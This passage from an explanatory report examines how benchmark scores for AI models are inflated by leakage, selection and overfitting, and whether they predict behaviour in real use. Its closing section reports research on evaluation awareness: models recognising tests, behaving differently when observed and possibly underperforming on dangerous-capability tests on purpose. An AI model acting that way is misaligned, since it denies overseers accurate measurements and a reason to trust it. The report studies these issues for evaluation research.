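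Abbas and colleagues propose measuring how often a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. Three independent guesses among four options would match on 6% of items. Qwen's agreement rose from 9% to 80% after it trained on half the Arabic items, but Mistral's changed only modestly even though its accuracy rose the most. The measure can also wrongly flag good models. A model that is right 80% of the time in each language would give the same answer in all three on at least 51% of items, even if its errors were unrelated across languages. Abbas and colleagues therefore present the measure as a diagnostic, not as proof of a leak.

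### How much exposure changes a score

A leaked item doesn't raise a model's score if the model would have answered it correctly anyway, or if it did not retain the answer. Leakage inflates the overall score by the share of items that leaked multiplied by the average effect on those items. If 20% of a benchmark leaked and exposure raised accuracy on those items by 10 percentage points, the overall score would rise by 2 points.

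*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect in a controlled experiment. Singh created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible values for one part of the program. A private list determined the correct value, so a model could not work it out through skill. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. For every task, one adapter was trained on its answer and the other was not, which prevents easy tasks from distorting the comparison.

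| Model and type of task | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, databases | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7 to 8.7) |
| Gemma 4 31B, databases | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9 to 11.5) |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0 to 5.6) |

Paraphrasing the tasks hardly changed the effect (3.2 to 10.3 points), and the effect remained positive when Singh restructured them (2.8 to 5.6 points). A model can therefore benefit from a leak and still do well on reworded items. This makes rewording a less reliable test for leaked facts, although it can still reveal memorised wording.

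The experiment is good evidence that exposure raises scores, but its figures shouldn't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. A model that remembered every answer would have gained 75 points, and these models gained only 4% to 14% of that, even though each training record appeared 32 times. Singh also ran the adapters at less than half their normal strength, and a different setting could have changed the effect. On real questions, models can often work out the answer, so remembering it adds less.

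### Comparing old and new items

When the training data and token probabilities are unavailable, a direct approach is to write new items of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the old and new items. The new items may be harder, so the evaluator also needs to test a model whose training ended before the old items became public, to see whether the two sets differ in difficulty. The figures below are illustrative.

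| Model | 1,000 old items | 200 new items | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 72% | 64% | 8 points |
| Earlier clean model | 62% | 59% | 3 points |

The clean model's fall suggests that the new items are about 3 points harder. The suspect model's excess fall is therefore 8 − 3 = 5 points. Treating the four scores as independent, its standard error is

√(0.72 × 0.28/1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36/200 + 0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + 0.59 × 0.41/200) = 5.3 points

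The 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 15 points, so the check is inconclusive. The interval includes both zero inflation and enough inflation to account for the suspect model's whole 10-point lead on the old items.

A paired analysis would typically lower the standard error to about 3.7 points, which is still too large. The evaluator would need about 2,400 new items, with one run per item, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of 5 points. Repeated runs would reduce that number, but with 200 new items the evaluator can reliably detect only a large leak.

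The new items also have to match the old ones closely. Braun gives the example of GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems written to match GSM8K in how many people could solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. For the X-ray test, the new scans would need to come from the same hospitals and types of machine, with the same mix of findings and the same method of setting the answer key. Scans from a different hospital could lower the suspect model's score even if nothing had leaked.

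A clean comparison model doesn't fully control for differences in difficulty. It is usually older and weaker than the model being tested, so a change that makes items harder may affect the two models by different amounts. Using several clean models of different abilities would show how much the expected fall in score varies.

Even a well-matched set can't reveal every kind of leak. If the new items come from published case reports in the suspect model's training data, its scores on both sets may be inflated, which would make the excess fall too small.

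## Checking for overfitting to the benchmark

A model can overfit to a benchmark without seeing any of its items. Developers can train it on material in the benchmark's style, adjust the prompt until the score rises, or test many versions and report only the best. Tests for leaked items won't reveal any of this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls such targeted optimisation "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from training on the test items.

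A gain from practice isn't necessarily overfitting. A model trained on thousands of X-rays should also get better at reading new ones.

### What selection alone can add

Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a model on 500 items, and each variant has a true accuracy of 70%. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The top-scoring variant should therefore score about 73%, although it is no better than the other nine.

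Real variants gain less from selection because their errors are correlated. They usually share a base model and answer the same items, so they tend to fail on the same ones. If the test happens to contain many easy items, all ten scores rise together, and choosing the highest adds nothing to that shared increase. When the correlation between errors is ρ, the expected gain from selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Wang's rule for the standard error of a paired difference implies a correlation of about 0.5 for typical pairs of models, and it may be higher for close variants.

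| Variants tested | Expected gain, independent errors | Expected gain, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 50 | 4.6 points | 3.3 points |

If the variants really differ, selection also finds better ones. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points and their errors are independent, the best of ten should score about 4.4 points above the average variant, and roughly half of that lead is real. Retesting the winner on new items gives an unbiased score. The same applies when choosing the best of several prompts.

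### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard based on people's votes. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then assigns each language model i a strength πᵢ, where the probability that model i beats model j is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). The site converts these strengths into scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and could choose which to publish. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. To see how much choosing among variants could raise a score, they submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two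 different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

Their simulation is less useful. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win about 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal model. It also says that the gain fades as new votes arrive, and that any company may test variants if the site has capacity.

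LMArena also points out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from such chance differences, so the overlap doesn't refute the criticism. LMArena's estimate of 11 points is more plausible than 100, though both sides have an interest in the result. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

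LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. If old and new votes count equally, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point bias to about 7 points. Counting only votes cast after the company chose its variant would remove the bias at once.

Limiting submissions reduces the bias at its source. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing perhaps three variants at a time and publishing every score, with no option to withdraw any. Publishing every score matters more than the limit, because a company restricted to three variants at a time could still test dozens over a year.

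### Practising for one kind of test

Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of training on the leaderboard's conversations. They gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model the same amount of further training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the data coming from Chatbot Arena. They compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

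| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to the leaderboard. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions marked by a model, so the result doesn't show how much the training would raise a score based on human votes. MMLU is also a poor comparison, because practice in conversation could make a model better at conversation in general without improving its answers to multiple-choice exam questions. A second set of open-ended questions, from people who don't use the site, would have been a better test. Brown and colleagues' training on 10,000 spatial items gives clearer evidence, because the gain was almost the same with or without the video.

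### Soft contamination

Training data can resemble a benchmark by accident as well as by design. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "soft contamination" for training on semantic duplicates, such as a reworded test item. They found many such duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, then tested how they affect scores.

Researchers split each of three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR tests reasoning about invented stories. Where they tried several kinds of duplicate, the table gives the range of results.

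| Benchmark | Training | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
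| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on duplicates of half the MuSR items raised accuracy on the other half by at least 20 points, about as much as training on exact copies did. Training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR items had almost no effect. The researchers call this "shallow generalization", meaning that the gain spreads to other items in the benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

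The other results don't show the same pattern. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic's puzzles hardly helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Half of that benchmark had already leaked into Olmo 3's training data, so many supposedly unseen items were not new to the model. Semantic duplicates of MBPP's Python exercises also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, by 11.7 points, which looks more like learning to program than overfitting.

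The MuSR result also has a weak control. The related benchmark used as the control, TrueDetective, is so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, while guessing would score about 24%. A model can improve at reasoning and still fail such a test. Spiesberger and colleagues sensibly recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance, but they couldn't do this in their own experiment.

They also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR items, four for each of 125 items. After ten passes through the data, three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, there was no gap halfway through training, and part of the final gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

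The experiment's rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples came from MBPP, whose exercises resemble code that is common online. The search had found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows that a small number of duplicates per item can raise scores on new items, but not that soft contamination has inflated any published MuSR score.

Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a further objection, that shallow generalisation may be good enough for most users if developers train models on every common kind of task. The objection is reasonable when the benchmark closely matches the work, but not when someone takes a high score on MuSR as evidence of general reasoning.

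### Altered, fresh and sister items

Rewording the items can reveal overfitting as well as leaks. Angulo and colleagues' rule of fixing the changes in advance matters here too, because an evaluator could otherwise easily keep trying changes until one lowers the score. The evaluator can change names or numbers, or add a clause that is irrelevant to the answer. For an X-ray question, the evaluator could change the patient's job but not height, which affects the risk of a collapsed lung.

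MaxxBench makes larger changes to 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. It alters the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's pass rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never added to the public projects, so the models couldn't have learned them from the projects' histories.

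The drops are probably too large to be chance, but they don't prove overfitting. An extra requirement gives a model another way to fail, so the altered tasks may be harder. The comparison doesn't include a model known not to have been tuned for DeepSWE, or programmers who tried both versions. If either group did equally well on both versions, the case for overfitting would be much stronger.

Writing fresh items by the original procedure avoids some of this difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this with GSM1k, a set of new problems matched to GSM8K. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no overfitting, and even the most affected families could solve many of the new problems. Models that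 were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops in accuracy, which suggests that leaked items were one cause.

This is good evidence that a famous public benchmark can remain informative for some models, but it doesn't rule out overfitting in later models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the base model of ERNIE 5.5 Flash, when allowed to keep generating text after its answers, reproduced 80% of GSM8K's test items with their solutions.

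A sister benchmark tests the same ability with different items, often under different rules, so the results depend on differences in difficulty as well as on overfitting. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a successor to the coding benchmark FrontierCode 1.1, gives scores for six models on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
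| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Every model scored lower on the new version, but the tasks were also harder. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average, and the marking is stricter. The drops varied between models, and SWE-2 went from third place to last. It may have been overfitted to the old tasks, or it may be worse than the other models at large changes. These scores don't show which, but testing the models on a third set of new tasks, similar in size to the old ones, could.

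Old results can also help detect overfitting. If models released after a benchmark was published do better on it than their scores on other benchmarks would predict, developers may have started training for it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a cross-benchmark test for such inflation. The test takes little effort, but a sudden gain could also come from a real advance in the one skill the benchmark measures.

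### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still raise the score | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Training on the items | Training in their style; selection, if developers see many scores | The chance to check the items and the answer key |
| Regular replacement | Tuning to the old items | Training for each new version | A steady comparison over time |
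| Generated items | Memorising particular answers | Learning the template | Little, if the generator is public |
| Blind testing by a third party | Developers seeing the items | Training in their style | Most of the means to check or repeat the test |

A held-out set is the easiest of these to set up, but it may not stay secret. When an evaluator tests a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check whether the developer has complied.

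Many evaluators already replace their benchmarks regularly. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in its current index and 14 "legacy" ones, including Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierCode 1.1. Scores on a new test can't be compared with earlier scores unless someone also runs a few older models on it. New questions may also repeat old ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received from Chatbot Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

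A program can easily generate unlimited test items by filling a template with new details for every test, but a developer can generate training items in the same way. Some of the MuSR duplicates that raised accuracy by 20 points were newly generated versions of existing items. Generated items therefore protect against memorised answers, but the generator needs new templates from time to time to protect against training on items in the same style.

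### NIST's tests on unseen data

In July 2026 NIST launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which a neutral body tests models on data it doesn't release. Organisations can supply data and a task, or submit a model. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests, in which a vision-language model receives text and images and answers in text.

| Field | Task | Trials | Measure |
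|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | A basic step in controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genomics | Reviewing possible variants in a human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function, which combines missed events and false alarms |

The genomics test is large enough for precise comparisons. An error rate of 10% on 10,000 independent trials would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. NIST also posts the results of every submitted system, along with the submitting organisation's name. A company can still submit several versions and advertise the best, but readers can see the other versions' results.

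According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), the programme began with results from a single model and will at first accept very few additional tests and models. It aims to reach hundreds of tasks. Submission is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can choose not to submit its model.

NIST's *FAQs* warn that performance on these tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. Keeping the data unreleased keeps the test items out of training, but it doesn't make three narrow tasks representative of scientific work. For example, a high score on the genomics test is no evidence that a model can read chest X-rays.

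### Blind on both sides

Outside testing has usually required one side to trust the other with a secret. Either the evaluator sends the questions to the developer, or the developer hands over the model's parameters, which competitors could copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

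Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a way to keep test questions from a model's developer. The model is tested inside a sealed computing environment, and cryptographic checks verify that Google can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the model's parameters. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an auditing organisation, tested it with unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own questions.

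The method lets an evaluator reuse secret questions, which matters when each one took an expert half an hour to write. However, it is only a pilot on a small model, and it addresses access rather than the quality of the questions. A sealed environment does not correct a wrong answer key, and it leaves fewer people able to notice the error.

### Publishing items that models can't learn from

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, want to avoid secrecy by publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but not train on. As a language model reads a question, it computes and stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token. To begin its answer, it needs only these stored numbers and its internal state at the last token, just before the final layer, but standard training needs the tokens themselves. The researchers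 therefore propose releasing the numbers and the correct answer, but not the text of the question.

Such a dataset would have to meet three conditions:

- nobody can recover the text at a reasonable cost;
- the model answers about as well as it would from the text;
- evaluators can convert the numbers for use in other models.

The third condition is necessary because every model has its own internal numbers. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest encoding the questions with one widely used "anchor" model and translating the result for each new model. They cite research in which simple mathematical maps connected parts of different networks, but translating a whole benchmark this way is harder. A translation error would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

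The first condition is also doubtful. If a model can answer a question from the stored numbers, someone might get it to repeat the question, and could then train on the text. Evaluators would also need access to a model's internals, which most companies don't give. For now this is a research proposal, not a reliable way to protect a benchmark.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders could find wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro, only because the items were public. If both benchmarks had been fully private, users would have had to trust the organisers' answer keys. Keeping items private can also favour the organisation that holds them, especially if it sells models or accepts payment from companies that do.

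The organisers can reduce this drawback by publishing the selection rules, the marking code and a few sample items, and by having an independent group check the private answer key. They can also publish each set of items when they retire it, so that others can look for faults and correct the old scores. Privacy law may rule out publishing patients' X-rays even after they are retired from the test. Radiologists from another hospital could instead check a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate. If they checked 200 items and found ten wrong keys, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 3% to 9%, which is more informative than a general assurance that experts reviewed the test.

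## Comparing scores with behaviour in use

Even a benchmark with sound items and no leaks only measures how a model did on a test. To find out whether the score predicts anything, evaluators have to measure what happens when people use the model. A score's predictive validity is how well it forecasts such an outcome, and is one part of construct validity.

### Testing whether a score predicts an outcome

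The evaluator chooses an outcome that matters in use, measures it for several models under the same conditions, and compares the results with the models' benchmark scores. For a chest X-ray tool, the outcome could be the share of collapsed lungs that radiologists miss while using the tool.

The main obstacle is the number of models. If ten models give a correlation of 0.7 between score and outcome, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.92. With 30 models it would run from 0.45 to 0.85, but few organisations can afford 30 trials with users. Measurement error also weakens the correlation:

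observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

Reliability is the share of the variation between models that isn't measurement error. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the evaluator should expect to observe a correlation of only 0.57. A weak correlation may therefore mean that the trial was too small.

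A score can also rank models correctly and still overstate how well they will do in use. To find out why, the evaluator needs to measure the model alone, people alone, and people using the model. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Model alone | People alone | People with the model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 80% | 80% | The model lacks the ability, and people ignore it |
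| 95% | 80% | 81% | The model has the ability, but users don't benefit |
| 95% | 80% | 92% | Users get most of the benefit |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | The model and the people make different mistakes, and people can tell when to trust it |

More medical training might help the model in the first row. In the second row, changing how the model asks questions and presents its advice would make more sense.

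### A trial of medical advice to the public

In the best-known test of this kind, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine that they had the symptoms described in a written scenario. The participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions on which they based their choice.

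Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on their combined list.

The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to each model 60 times.

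| Model | Alone: names a relevant condition | Alone: chooses the right action | With a user: mentions a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of up to about 48%.

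The models could identify the conditions, but their users didn't benefit from this. The course of action was a different problem, because the models themselves were often wrong. Even a user who followed their advice exactly would have made the wrong choice in more than four cases out of ten.

The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% probably exaggerates the loss, because the scoring didn't penalise wrong guesses. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that gives a longer list has a better chance of including a relevant one. The comparison with the control group is less affected, since both groups were people answering the same question.

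### Where the information got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Participants then left many of these conditions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, while 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers were correct. Participants therefore did only slightly better than chance at choosing correct suggestions.

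The researchers also read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. One user with gallstone symptoms didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. Another model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

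In the most serious example, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, caused in this scenario by bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency room. Only the second had said the headache came on suddenly. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The Star, 2026). Suddenness is an important clue, but a doctor who heard the first description would have asked about it.

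Most medical benchmarks can't detect this failure because they supply a complete case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing stage the "preformulation gap", meaning the difference between what a patient first says and a case ready for diagnosis. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new patients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them. A benchmark that provides the history therefore leaves much of the doctor's work untested.

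### Why exams and simulated patients didn't predict the result

Bean and colleagues tested whether MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, would have revealed the problem. They selected 236 questions about the relevant conditions and compared each model's accuracy with its users' results on the matching scenario. The models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark. There was little correlation overall between the models' scores and their users' scores, and in several cases a model scored more than 80% while its users scored less than 20%.

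This is strong evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee good results with users, but weaker evidence that exam scores predict nothing. Some scenarios had few matching exam questions, such as six on tinnitus, and 80% accuracy on six questions has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The trial also included only three models, whose users did about equally well, so it couldn't test whether exams identify the better model.

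For the second method, GPT-4o played the patient. It received the scenario, an instruction to act as someone without medical knowledge, and the same questions as the human participants. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right action 57% of the time, much better than the human participants. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

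Where simulated patients' accuracy on the action was 10 points higher, real users' accuracy was only 2 to 3 points higher. For conditions, the two accuracies were unrelated. A newer model with better instructions might imitate patients more faithfully, but an evaluator would need to compare it with real users before relying on it.

### Limits of the trial and later evidence

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions. The participants weren't ill and received £2.25 each, so they had less reason to persist than someone in pain. But they could consult a written description of their symptoms, which a real patient doesn't have. The scenarios covered common conditions, and results could differ for rare ones.

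The trial also can't rule out an improvement of a few percentage points in choosing the right action, although it found that models didn't help with this. With 600 responses per group, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 5.6 points either side of the estimate, and slightly further because most participants answered twice.

Later trials used newer models, but none with reported results has repeated the comparison with the public's usual sources. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. One version of the chatbot had minimal instructions, while the other followed a set procedure, asking about the patient's situation, explaining what to expect and suggesting questions for the doctor. After using the structured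 version, 73.8% of participants felt prepared, compared with 57.0% after the minimal one. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design also rated the structured version's help as comprehensive more often (67.2% against 50.6%).

Both groups used the same model, so a benchmark score for Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't have predicted the difference. This supports the view that how a model conducts a conversation matters as well as its knowledge. But every participant had a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot is better than a search engine. Feeling prepared also doesn't necessarily mean getting better care, and only 95 of the 866 conversations led to a follow-up response two weeks later.

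A registered trial in China should be closer to a repeat. According to Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, it assigns members of the public to DeepSeek or a search engine and compares their answers with their first guesses.

People with medical training seem better able to use a model's knowledge. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. The results for qualified doctors are mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and a 2025 trial in which doctors using it made better treatment decisions but took more time. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis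 whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors with AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

Testing newer models without users can't settle the matter either. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The tool recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) ran scripted cases on six models, keeping the medical facts the same while changing the wording or the required form of the answer. As its title indicates, part of the measured failure comes from the format. Neither study tested what patients would choose to mention or whether they would follow the advice.

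### Evidence from paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to economic usefulness. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

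The early result shows that high benchmark scores don't guarantee success at paid work. By February 2026, the best models had reached 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but a few months earlier the best agent had completed hardly any of the freelance projects. The coding scores therefore shouldn't be read as the share of a professional's work that an agent could take over. They weren't necessarily wrong, since the two tests cover different work.

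The rise to 41.3% is a large change in what agents can do, but its value to a client also depends on the cost of finding the failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a professional charges $200 for a project, and that running an agent and checking its work costs $40. If the client tries the agent first and pays the professional when it fails, the average cost is

$40 + (1 − success rate) × $200

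At a success rate of 2.5% this comes to $235, so trying the agent wastes money. At 21% it is $198, about the same as hiring the professional straight away, and at 41.3% it is $157. If checking took an extra $50 of the client's time, even the best agent would no longer save money. The calculation assumes that the client notices every failure.

The index depends on people's judgement of finished work, while many benchmarks rely on automatic scores. To check whether these scores are a good substitute, an evaluator can ask practitioners whether they would accept the same work. Suppose model A passes the tests on 140 of 200 programming tasks and model B on 120, but experienced programmers would accept 70 of A's solutions and 84 of B's. A then leads by 10 percentage points on the automatic score but trails by 7 on acceptance.

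Comparisons show that such reversals are a real risk. Feng and colleagues' panel of judge models ranked four clinical systems quite differently from how physicians ranked them, and lenient tests in SWE-bench Pro let some incomplete solutions pass.

Evaluators who want to know whether patients feel better prepared should ask the patients, because clinicians' ratings may not match theirs. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between clinicians' ratings of a conversation and the patient's own. They tested for correlations larger than 0.30, so weaker ones may exist.

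### Models that can tell a test from real use

Scores may also fail to predict behaviour in use because the model behaves differently when tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than usual, or worse because it infers that its actions have no consequences. It could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

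In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get a useful result or to assess the model. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated an evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Within each company's models, the newest did best.

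Some of the signal is unrelated to testing. In a separate experiment, differences in which model had written a real-use transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most natural. The researchers correct for this where they can. They also treat their results as an upper limit, because a model that can classify a finished transcript when asked may not consider, while working, whether it is being tested.

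The six open models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) seldom mentioned being tested. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the replies to a test of honesty. Yet in every model, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The strength of this pattern was only weakly correlated with whether a reply mentioned a test (a correlation below 0.19). Reading a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested is therefore not enough to rule out awareness. But the internal pattern may partly reflect topic or style, since the test prompts and real prompts came from different collections.

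Neither study measured whether models act on what they recognise. The evidence on that is mixed:

- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed signs of awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.
- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of the compliance gap, the difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on whether it believes it is under observation. The gap exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models.
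- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing statements of awareness in open models' reasoning has at most small effects on their answers. It also cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations, learned in training, may make models behave more safely without any such statement.

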